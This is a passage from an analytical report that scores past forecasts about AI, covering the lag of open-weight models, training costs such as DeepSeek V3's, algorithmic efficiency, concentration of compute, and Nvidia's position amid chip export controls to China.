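| Dborin's 18 benchmarks: a constant lag of about five months | None | Partly right. The lag persisted, but was nearer three months on a general index |
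| Interconnects: open models don't keep up in every area | None | Right so far |

### Aschenbrenner's forecast that open models would fade

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted the opposite. According to *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), he expected open source to fade while secret methods gave American companies a durable advantage. Much of his policy advice followed from this. He thought America's lead in compute would become a lasting national advantage if the companies guarded their methods and weights closely enough.

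The expectation was reasonable at the time. GPT-4 had been out for 15 months, and no open model had matched it by the method Epoch AI used that year. Llama 3.1 405B matched it the following month.

The scorecard calls this Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. It says that by mid-2026, DeepSeek V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max were three to six months behind the frontier, cost a fraction as much as frontier models, and included real design innovations. Qwen may be a poor example of an open-weight model, since Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, an earlier model in the same line, as available only through Alibaba's service, but DeepSeek V4 is enough to support the point.

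The scorecard's author, who posts as Edison, concedes that Aschenbrenner may have meant only that the very best models would stay closed, which they have. Edison chose a broader reading because the policy advice depends on it. There is little reason to treat weights as state secrets if a rival can download a model nearly as good a few months later.

One commenter replied that the prediction hadn't clearly failed, because open models were still far behind and investors wouldn't be putting so much money into the closed companies if they thought the lead was worthless. Edison partly agreed, saying that open models had not faded as predicted, but that it was still undecided whether the leaders had a lasting advantage. Investors may be paying for the chance to sell each new ability first, which is worth a lot even if everyone has that ability six months later.

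Edison argued in the scorecard that distillation counts against Aschenbrenner, since secrecy gives little protection if rivals can learn from a model's answers. In the comments on Jamie Harris's *How did Leopold do?* (2026), another review of the same essay, Edison was less sure and wondered whether "right mechanism, wrong conclusion" would be fairer. Secret methods might have protected the leaders if they hadn't also been selling access to the models built with those methods.

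Under the scoring rule, the prediction that open models would fade is wrong so far. Even the longest estimate of their lag for 2026, ten months on private tests, is shorter than the 16 months open models took to match GPT-4. The best evidence for Aschenbrenner's side is that the gap on those 17 benchmarks has grown since early 2025, but open models would have to fall much further behind to count as having faded. His claim about a durable advantage is too vague to score because he doesn't say how many months count as durable.

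Edison has said in advance that two things would reopen the verdict. The first is open models lagging by more than about 18 months for two generations of frontier models in a row. The second is that someone shows open models owe much of their performance to distillation, and the closed companies find a lasting way to stop it.

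## Computing power: predictions that frontier models would become cheap to train

Open-weight models save their users the cost of training, but somebody still has to pay it. Forecasters have given three reasons to expect that small developers would soon be able to afford it. The first is that better methods would make large budgets unnecessary. The second is that extra compute would stop improving models, so the biggest spenders would gain nothing by spending more. The third is that people would pool their computers over the internet and train frontier models without owning a data centre.

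A prediction of this kind comes true only if the frontier itself gets cheaper to reach, not just last year's best model.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek published its V3 model in December 2024 and estimated in the technical report that training had cost $5.576 million. It had used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, and it priced each hour at $2, as if it had rented the chips. Pre-training took about 96% of the hours, and the rest were used to teach the model to handle long documents and to fine-tune it.

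DeepSeek noted that the figure left out earlier research and trial runs. It also left out salaries, data and the purchase of the chips, which DeepSeek owned. A month later, SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. The research compute for V3 alone would have cost much less. If the final run used 12% to 23% of that compute, as at Z.ai and MiniMax, all of it together cost $24 million to $46 million.

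The saving was real, though. Meta had needed 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, about 11 times as many, and V3 was the better model on most tests. Much of the difference comes from one design choice. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter that the model uses on each token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of tokens

Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, and training it on 15.6 trillion tokens took Meta 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, a design known as a mixture of experts. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, 11.5 times fewer. Google researchers had published such designs years earlier, so DeepSeek's rivals could use them too. DeepSeek's own contribution was largely the engineering that made a model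 this large train efficiently on chips with slow connections between them.

V3 got little attention outside the industry until 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Many news reports then gave V3's training cost as R1's. DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000, so those reports understated the total only slightly.

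On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost about $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any American company up to then. Investors evidently feared that AI companies would need far fewer chips. President Trump drew a similar conclusion that day and called it good news, because companies would no longer have to spend so much. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, instead predicted that AI use would "skyrocket" as the technology became more efficient, as coal use did in nineteenth-century Britain when steam engines improved.

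Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in an essay two days later that DeepSeek's V3 was roughly in line with the trend. He said it came close to American models seven to ten months older, at a lower but not dramatically lower cost. He expected developers to put any savings into smarter models. Amodei was also arguing for limits on chip exports to China, which would have looked pointless if DeepSeek no longer needed many chips.

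The companies invested even more in 2025 than they had announced. Meta had said three days before the crash that it would invest $60 billion to $65 billion that year, and it invested about $72 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced $75 billion the week after the crash and spent about $91 billion. Amazon announced about $100 billion and spent about $131 billion. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, according to Epoch AI.

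Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by June 2026, investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations within months. They would then have to borrow or draw on savings to keep building.

The idea that DeepSeek would lead companies to buy less compute was wrong, as this spending shows. But the companies may not have needed everything they bought, and they didn't buy it all for training. OpenAI used more of its compute for research than for serving customers in 2024, but split it about evenly between the two in 2025.

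### "Totally hopeless"

DeepSeek's price also drew new attention to a remark by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. At an event in Delhi in June 2023, the venture capitalist Rajan Anandan asked him whether three very good Indian engineers with $10 million could build something substantial in foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Altman replied that "it's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models" and that they shouldn't try. In the same answer, he said that it was their job to try anyway and that he believed both things.

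News reports turned this into a dismissal of India. C. P. Gurnani, then head of the Indian technology company Tech Mahindra, replied "challenge accepted". Altman complained on Twitter that people had taken him out of context. He wrote that the question had been about $10 million, and that he still thought that wouldn't work, but he had told them to try. He thought a better question was what a start-up could do that nobody had done before.

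He softened the remark when he returned to Delhi in February 2025, the week after the DeepSeek panic. He said that it had applied to a particular time, and that staying at the frontier of pre-training was still expensive. But he said developers had since learned a lot about distillation and about training small reasoning models, which weren't cheap but were within reach. He thought India should be a leader in AI.

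DeepSeek doesn't refute the 2023 remark, although its $5.6 million was well under Anandan's $10 million. Anandan had asked about a whole company's budget, and DeepSeek had about 200 people and a large stock of chips. Tech Mahindra's model for Hindi and its dialects comes closer to a test. Gurnani said in 2024 that the company had built it in five months for under $5 million. It was useful to people whom the leading models served badly, but it didn't compete with OpenAI's.

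Altman's prediction is therefore right so far if "compete" means reaching the frontier, but it looks much worse if the word means matching the model OpenAI had when he spoke. V3 passed the original GPT-4 within 19 months of his prediction, and its final training run cost less than $10 million. Stanford University's AI Index had estimated that the training compute for GPT-4 cost $78 million, about 14 times as much as V3's final run. But OpenAI had released o1 by the time V3 came out, and a start-up with GPT-4's abilities would have had little to sell in competition with it.

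### How quickly methods improve

Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI helps explain why estimates of efficiency growth range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. For one of its sources, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind put models from different years on a single scale. They analysed the results in three ways and got a different estimate each time.

| What the researchers measured | Gain per year | Range of uncertainty |
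|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, models from 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's statistical model (2025) | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct observation | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, simpler regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| MIRI, models from 2023 to 2025, median | 16-fold | |
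| MIRI, the same models, weighted average | 60-fold | |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. The lowest stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason, while MIRI's analysis starts that year and includes some of the gains from later stages of training. MIRI's figure also ranges from 16-fold to 60-fold depending only on which average is used. Aaron Scher, who made the estimate, expected about 20-fold for the following year and thought anything from 2-fold to 200-fold was plausible.

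MIRI's data include only a few models at each level of ability, and at one level its method gave an estimate of a 30,000-fold gain per year. Statistical models use more of the data but need stronger assumptions. Ho's own model relied on the false assumption that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill showed that this assumption could make progress look up to nine times faster than it was.

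It also isn't clear that these gains come from better algorithms. DeepSeek released V3 almost six years after OpenAI released GPT-2, so a tenfold gain each year would make V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. Ho doubts that the two designs differ by nearly that much. He thinks much of the gain comes from better training data, including data that stronger models generated. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of the training compute, but only because BERT had already been trained.

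A small company can copy a new method more easily than it can invent one. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an Epoch AI paper by a team at the University of Chicago, found that the most valuable past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good in small trials but failed in large ones.

The disagreement matters less than it seems for anyone waiting to afford an existing capability. A training run that costs $100 million today would cost $10 million in about two years if efficiency improved threefold a year, in one year if it improved tenfold, and in seven months if it improved 60-fold. Cheaper chips would shorten each wait.

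### Cheaper answers and bigger open models

Prices for using AI have fallen even faster than most estimates of how quickly training has become more efficient. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of hard science questions for about $0.30 a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for $0.0004, a roughly 725-fold drop in under 18 months (Tabarrok 2026, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*).

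The decline in that example is steeper than the average of 13-fold a year that Roodman (2026) estimated in *The plunging price of thought*. According to Roodman's summary with Lynette Bye, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), this average is four times the pace at which DNA sequencing got cheaper and 18 times the pace for lithium batteries. The rate varies widely between tasks. A study cited in *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on a harder set.

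Both models in Tabarrok's example came from OpenAI. He argues that open models are less of a threat than they appear, because the leading companies keep lowering the price of any given level of ability while also improving their best models. A rival that spends a year matching o3 then has to compete with OpenAI's own cheaper equivalent. Prices can therefore collapse without an incumbent losing its place, which is hard to reconcile with the usual idea of a commodity.

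Strong models also run on home computers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download, needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI finds that it does far better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, although both took about the same amount of compute to train. In 2020 only a few organisations could have trained GPT-3, and nobody could have run it on a home computer.

The best open models are now too big to run on a single consumer graphics card. The largest LLaMA model of early 2023 had 65 billion parameters, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 43 times as many. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, the combined memory of about 44 top consumer graphics cards. A hospital or university could rent enough chips to run it, but training such a model takes many more.

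### Whether extra compute still pays

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, doubting that networks would keep getting more reliable as they grew. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later. In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the era of ever larger models was ending and that the company would improve them in other ways. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had been a leading advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling pre-training had levelled off.

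Sara Hooker, who used to lead research at the AI company Cohere, has made the most careful case. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changes quickly, so developers can't rely on more chips to improve their models. She notes that small new models often beat much larger old ones. Researchers can also delete many of a trained network's weights with little loss in performance, which suggests that large networks use their size inefficiently. A lot of recent progress has come from better data, fine-tuning and giving models more time to answer, all of which can cost much less than a bigger pre-training run.

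One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi that was over 22 times as large. But Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the formula above, training the small model took about a fifth as much compute as training Falcon, and nearly twice as much as training BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters. Small models have improved partly because developers use so much compute to train them.

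Later evidence partly supports Hooker. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was the better model. Ho observed in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. In 2026, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of was still the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, though the leading companies no longer publish such figures.

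However, the leading companies have sped up their purchases of compute, which they wouldn't have done if it had stopped being useful. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The companies use compute to run more experiments, let models practise on problems for longer, and answer customers. Hooker argues persuasively that the size of one pre-training run is a poor guide to a model's ability, but that doesn't mean a company with little compute can keep up with one that has a lot. Hooker has since co-founded a start-up, Adaption Labs, that is betting on alternatives to scale.

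### Training over the internet

When Emad Mostaque resigned as head of the image-generation company Stability AI in March 2024, he wrote that nobody would beat centralised AI with more centralised AI. He and others hoped that volunteers could train large models together by sharing their computers, as volunteers had once done to search for radio signals from other civilisations.

The main obstacle is communication between chips. At each training step, every chip uses some of the data to calculate how each weight should change, and the chips combine their results before the next step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, one set of changes takes up about 20 gigabytes. Sending it over a home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would take 27 minutes, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

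DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each group of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before sharing its changes with the others. In their experiments, this cut communication between groups about 500-fold with little harm to the model. The start-up Prime Intellect built on the method in October 2024, when it invited anyone to help train a 10-billion-parameter model called INTELLECT-1. It described the model as a step towards open-source artificial general intelligence.

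The run worked, but contributors used servers with eight H100 chips each rather than many small computers. At most 14 servers took part at once. Training the model on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²² operations. The largest documented run of this kind as of March 2026, Covenant-72B, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's total.

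Epoch AI had found a similar gap in December 2025, and estimated that training runs over the internet were growing about 20-fold a year while frontier runs grew fivefold. If both rates held, the gap would close in about five years. The rates probably won't hold, because expanding 20-fold is much easier from a dozen servers than from thousands. Contributors with that much hardware could also rent it out instead.

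Methods for training across several sites also help the leading companies. Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centres, which let it use more chips than one site could hold. Training can therefore be spread across many sites that all belong to one company. Prime Intellect, by contrast, used a single cluster of 512 chips for INTELLECT-3, which it released in November 2025, and started from a model that Z.ai had already pre-trained.

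### How the predictions turned out

| Prediction | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall | None | Wrong. Models kept improving as developers used more compute |
| Altman, April 2023: the era of ever larger models is ending, and models will improve in other ways | None | Partly right. Reasoning training was another way, but models kept growing |
| Altman, June 2023: a team with $10 million can't compete in training foundation models | None | Right so far at the frontier, though such a budget soon covered a final run that beat GPT-4 |
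| State of AI Report, 2023: a developer spends over $1 billion to train one model | October 2024 | Wrong |
| Mostaque, 2024: decentralised AI is the way to beat centralised AI | None | Wrong so far. The largest known run is about a thousandth of the frontier |
| Trump, January 2025: AI companies won't have to spend as much | None | Wrong on total spending, right on the cost of a fixed capability |
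| Nadella, January 2025: greater efficiency makes AI use soar | None | Right |
| Hooker, 2025: more training compute is an unreliable way to improve models | None | Partly right. Some better models took less, but leaders still gain from having more compute |

The billion-dollar forecast was also wrong, but because it overestimated the cost of training a frontier model. Nine months after the deadline, Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 had cost about $490 million to train. That was still over six times Stanford's estimate for GPT-4 and nearly 90 times DeepSeek's figure for V3.

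### Who has the computing power

Ownership of AI hardware hasn't spread as AI capabilities have become cheaper. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The figures are rough because they don't cover every owner, but they show ownership becoming more concentrated, which is the opposite of what optimists about small developers expected.

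OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. A newcomer can start as they did, by renting, and can use the same suppliers, so it needs customers or investors more than it needs a data centre.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A market with one company scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten scores 1,000. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts cloud computing at 1,410 and the use of frontier models at about 1,150, both below American regulators' threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. Markets for chip components score several times higher.

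These scores are consistent with the 71%, because five companies with 14.2% each would add only about 1,000 points to the index. Customers can therefore have a fair choice of suppliers even when five companies hold most of the hardware.

Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes how an advantage in compute could reinforce itself. More compute makes better models, which attract customers, whose payments fund more compute. Anthropic's growth fits this account, but Meta's experience doesn't. At the end of 2025, Meta's AI lab used the equivalent of about 1 million H100 chips and Anthropic used 1.2 million, by Epoch AI's median estimates, yet Meta's models have stayed well behind Anthropic's.

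The leaders also can't keep growing at their recent pace. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. If those five used 45%, and their compute kept growing fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.6-fold, they would be using all of it in under two years. Epoch AI reports that growth in new capacity has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since.

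The gap in computing power is wider between countries than between companies. About 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. One of China's largest AI data centres is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and company documents to estimate that the campus has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

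Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips and its cost at $6.4 billion. That is about $79,000 per H100 equivalent, compared with $50,000 at the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Huawei's chips are less efficient, so it needs more chips, power and cooling to do the same work.

At the speed DeepSeek achieved, Horinger's chips could repeat the V3 training run in about a day and a half, but a run the size of Grok 4's would take seven months.

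Horinger is also growing more slowly than its American rivals. Epoch AI projects that it will reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, a rise of about three-quarters. The capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, Horinger would have less than 3% of the largest site's capacity in early 2028.

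## Chips: predictions that Nvidia and its suppliers would lose their hold

Huawei's site at Horinger trails its American rivals partly because Huawei can't use the best suppliers. Only a few companies can provide the machines, factories and memory needed to make the best AI chips, and the United States and its allies restrict what those companies sell to China. Some forecasters have predicted that Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, would lose its market to rivals. Others have argued over whether export controls would hold back China's chipmakers or push them to do without foreign suppliers.

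### From lithography machine to cloud

A chip factory uses light to print circuits on discs of silicon called wafers. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells machines that print with it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) shows one that weighs 165 tons.

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD send their chip designs to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data quickly. Nearly all of this memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC then joins the memory to the processor, a step called advanced packaging.

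Epoch AI estimates that those four designers used over 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and memory in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced wafers. So packaging and memory were the main limits on how many AI chips the world could make. TSMC's packaging capacity grew about fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and demand still exceeded supply. A rival with a better chip design would still have to compete with Nvidia for packaging and memory.

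Three companies have 74% of the market for chip design software. Nvidia's own software, CUDA, is a toolkit that saves AI developers from writing complex functions themselves. *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) explains that a company that builds its products on CUDA has to rework its code before it can use another designer's chips. Most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, the three largest of which have 63% of the market.

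Akimitsu compares these steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of squared market shares. In high-bandwidth memory, shares of 57%, 22% and 21% give an index of 4,174. Dividing 10,000 by this gives 2.4, so the market is as concentrated as one with 2.4 companies of equal size.

| Step | Main suppliers | Share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | 100% | 10,000 |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC | About 90% | At least 8,100 |
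| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 100% together | 4,174 |
| Chip-design software | Three companies | 74% together | 2,030 |
| Cloud | Three companies | 63% together | 1,410 |
| Use of frontier models | About a dozen companies | 19% for the largest | About 1,150 |

The fabrication score is the square of TSMC's share. The other scores are for July 2026, though many of the market shares used to calculate them date from 2025.

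The index is also very high for some raw materials. China produces about 99% of the world's gallium, a metal used in electronics, so gallium scores 9,804. China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu argues that a shortage would endanger chipmakers, while a higher price would hardly matter. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a tenfold rise in its price would make the chip only 0.9% more expensive, but a factory with no gallium couldn't make the chip.

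Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* that trouble at a step with few suppliers can spread to everyone downstream. According to Akimitsu, antitrust authorities can do little about it because the most concentrated steps are under foreign or state control.

### Many companies, two countries

The market for AI models looks competitive if the index is calculated by company, and concentrated if it is calculated by country. If ten companies each produced a tenth of the world's models, the index by company would be 10 × 10² = 1,000. If five of them were American and five were Chinese, the index by country would be 50² + 50² = 5,000.

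Akimitsu found this pattern in counts of model releases. The index by company was about 490 in 2025, while the index by country rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. But the 2026 figure covers only 23 models. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models counted and American ones released 68, which gives an index by country of a little over 4,000. The index by country has therefore probably risen since 2023, but by less than the 2026 figure indicates.

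Counting releases also gives a minor model as much weight as the best one. China released more models than the United States in 2025, but American companies still had the most capable ones.

The low score for model use has a similar weakness. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% of its traffic in July 2026, but its figures leave out the many OpenAI and Anthropic customers who buy directly from those companies. In the chatbot figures that Abbott and Marar cite, products built on OpenAI's models had 73.9% of use. That share alone would give an index of 5,461, about three times the level at which American regulators call a market highly concentrated.

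### The predictions about Nvidia

Estimates of Nvidia's market share range from about half to nearly all, depending on what they count. The research firm TechInsights put Nvidia's 2023 share at 98% of data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip Nvidia sells. That figure therefore excludes Google's rival design, the tensor processing unit (TPU).

In *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 90%. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put its share of AI computing power at about three-fifths.

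| Period | Estimate | What it measures | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | TechInsights | Data-centre GPUs | 98% |
| 2025 | Akimitsu | AI chips | About 86% |
| End of 2025 | Epoch AI | Number of AI chips sold so far | About half |
| End of 2025 | Epoch AI | Computing power of AI chips in use | Over 66% |
| August 2026 | 虎嗅网 | AI chip market | About 90% |
| November 2026 | Koh | High-end data-centre chips | About 80% |
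| November 2026 | Hindustan Times | AI computing power | About 60% |

Market figures can miss chips that Google makes for its own use. Figures that measure revenue also give Nvidia extra weight because its prices are high. Its best chips cost about $30,000 each, and its profit margin is about 75%.

The two estimates of computing power are the most comparable, and they suggest Nvidia's share fell slightly in 2026. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It also rates chips by their theoretical maximum speed, which they may not reach in practice.

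Some predictions by Nvidia's rivals are easy to check. In October 2023 Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, forecast over $2 billion in sales of data-centre GPUs for 2024, and AMD sold more than $5 billion. That was still under 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue over roughly the same period. Intel forecast over $500 million in 2024 sales of its Gaudi chips and missed the target. In November 2025 Su said AMD could win a double-digit share of the market within three to five years.

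State of AI Report has mostly predicted that Nvidia would keep its lead. In 2022 it predicted that a well-known chip start-up would close or sell for less than half its latest valuation within a year. None did in time, though the Japanese company SoftBank bought the British start-up Graphcore in 2024 for a reported sum of about $600 million, less than a quarter of its 2020 valuation. In 2024 the report predicted that challengers would not meaningfully weaken Nvidia's position, and a year later it judged that prediction correct.

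It is fair to count the prediction as correct if "position" means sales, but more debatable if the word covers all AI computing. By the end of 2025, Google's own chips provided almost a fifth of the world's AI computing capacity, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

| Prediction | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, 2021: a large company buys one of five named chip start-ups | October 2022 | Wrong |
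| State of AI Report, 2021: ASML's market value reaches $500 billion | October 2022 | Wrong. It was about $165 billion |
| State of AI Report, 2022: a well-known chip start-up closes or sells cheaply | October 2023 | Wrong. Graphcore's sale came in 2024 |
| AMD, 2023: over $2 billion in data-centre GPU sales | End of 2024 | Right |
| Intel, 2024: over $500 million from Gaudi chips | End of 2024 | Wrong |
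| State of AI Report, 2024: challengers make no meaningful dent in Nvidia's position | October 2025 | Right on sales |
| AMD, 2025: a double-digit market share is possible in three to five years | 2030 | Too vague to score, because "possible" allows either outcome |

Start-ups have had little effect so far. About 150 companies are working on more than 200 AI chip designs, according to 虎嗅网, many of them for inference (running finished models). But *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) describes Nvidia as extending its dominance into that market.

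### Google and Amazon as suppliers

The strongest challenge comes from companies that are also among Nvidia's biggest customers. Google used to keep nearly all its TPUs in its own data centres, where others could only rent them. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Google would sell them to outside customers, including at least one million for Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic confirmed their deal that October. Anthropic has since arranged for about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. If each chip needs about 2,000 watts, including cooling and other equipment, that is enough for about 1.75 million.

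Broadcom helps Google design TPUs and supplies the finished chips. It shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Those chips had the combined computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments. Google's entire stock of TPUs at the end of 2025 was equivalent to just under 4 million H100s.

Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's quarterly AI chip revenue rose 221% in a year, to $16.7 billion. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the company has also begun shipping the first chip OpenAI helped design. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, said on the earnings call that Google's newest TPU was at least comparable to Nvidia's Vera Rubin chip, but he has an obvious interest in saying so.

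Amazon has published less about its Trainium chips, which Anthropic uses. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in 2026 that the chip business would have annual revenue of more than $25 billion if it were a separate company, according to 中财网's *AI万亿芯片市场爆发 英伟达面临云巨头自研围堵* (2026). Analysts expected Nvidia to have revenue of nearly $92 billion in a single quarter.

Academic papers show much less change. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts the chips that researchers name in their papers and finds that challengers to Nvidia are "still mostly not succeeding". Mentions of AMD chips rose from 251 to 472 in a year, but mentions of TPUs fell 7%. The leading companies publish little about their hardware, so papers are poor evidence of which chips those companies use.

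These new suppliers make AI companies less dependent on Nvidia, but they hardly reduce the industry's dependence on TSMC. If Nvidia designs 80% of AI chips and Google 20%, the concentration index is 80² + 20² = 6,800. If they later have half the market each, the index falls to 5,000. But if TSMC makes every chip for both companies, the index for fabrication stays at 10,000.

The real companies are in a similar position. SemiAnalysis describes Nvidia, Google and Amazon as competing for the same advanced wafers at TSMC. Samsung's factories have started doing some work for Nvidia's data-centre business, which spreads production a little, but Samsung and TSMC both still rely on ASML's machines.

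Anthropic also gives up some independence by buying from Google, because Google develops rival models and Nvidia's main business is selling chips.

### Export controls and Chinese chips

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023 and again in April 2025, then partly loosened them later that year. The United States and several allies also restrict sales of chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory. Without EUV machines, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has to print fine circuits in several passes with older machines, which costs more and causes more defects.

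In May 2023 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told the Financial Times that if China couldn't buy American chips, "they'll just build it themselves". Peter Wennink, who then ran ASML, had said much the same about chipmaking machines in January, though he expected it to take time. Both companies stood to lose Chinese sales.

Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year.

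That figure looks too low. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounted for about 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025. The five largest designers had sold roughly 20 million since 2022, or about 5 million a year. Sales were growing, so 6% of the 2025 total should be more than 300,000 chips. But Kessler's figure was for production, and some of Huawei's chips contained parts that TSMC had made earlier, so Chinese factories may have produced fewer chips than Huawei sold.

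Chinese companies have taken over much of their home market. Epoch AI found that Huawei passed Nvidia in 2025 as China's largest source of AI computing power, at least nominally. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese designers had more than half the market by July 2026. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) expects the two companies to dominate it. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, has said that its Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

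Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market can rise even as China gets fewer chips. Suppose China buys 900,000 foreign chips and 100,000 domestic ones in a year. The next year, export controls cut foreign sales to 100,000, and domestic production doubles to 200,000. The domestic share rises from 10% to 67%, but the country gets 70% fewer chips.

Something like this may have happened. Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power had fallen to just over 5% by the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates could make up about a third of China's total. Huawei passed Nvidia in China partly because Nvidia's official exports had stopped.

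It's also hard to know how much of Huawei's progress is due to the controls on AI chips. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) traces Chinese companies' concern about foreign chips back to May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist. China was already subsidising its chip industry before then.

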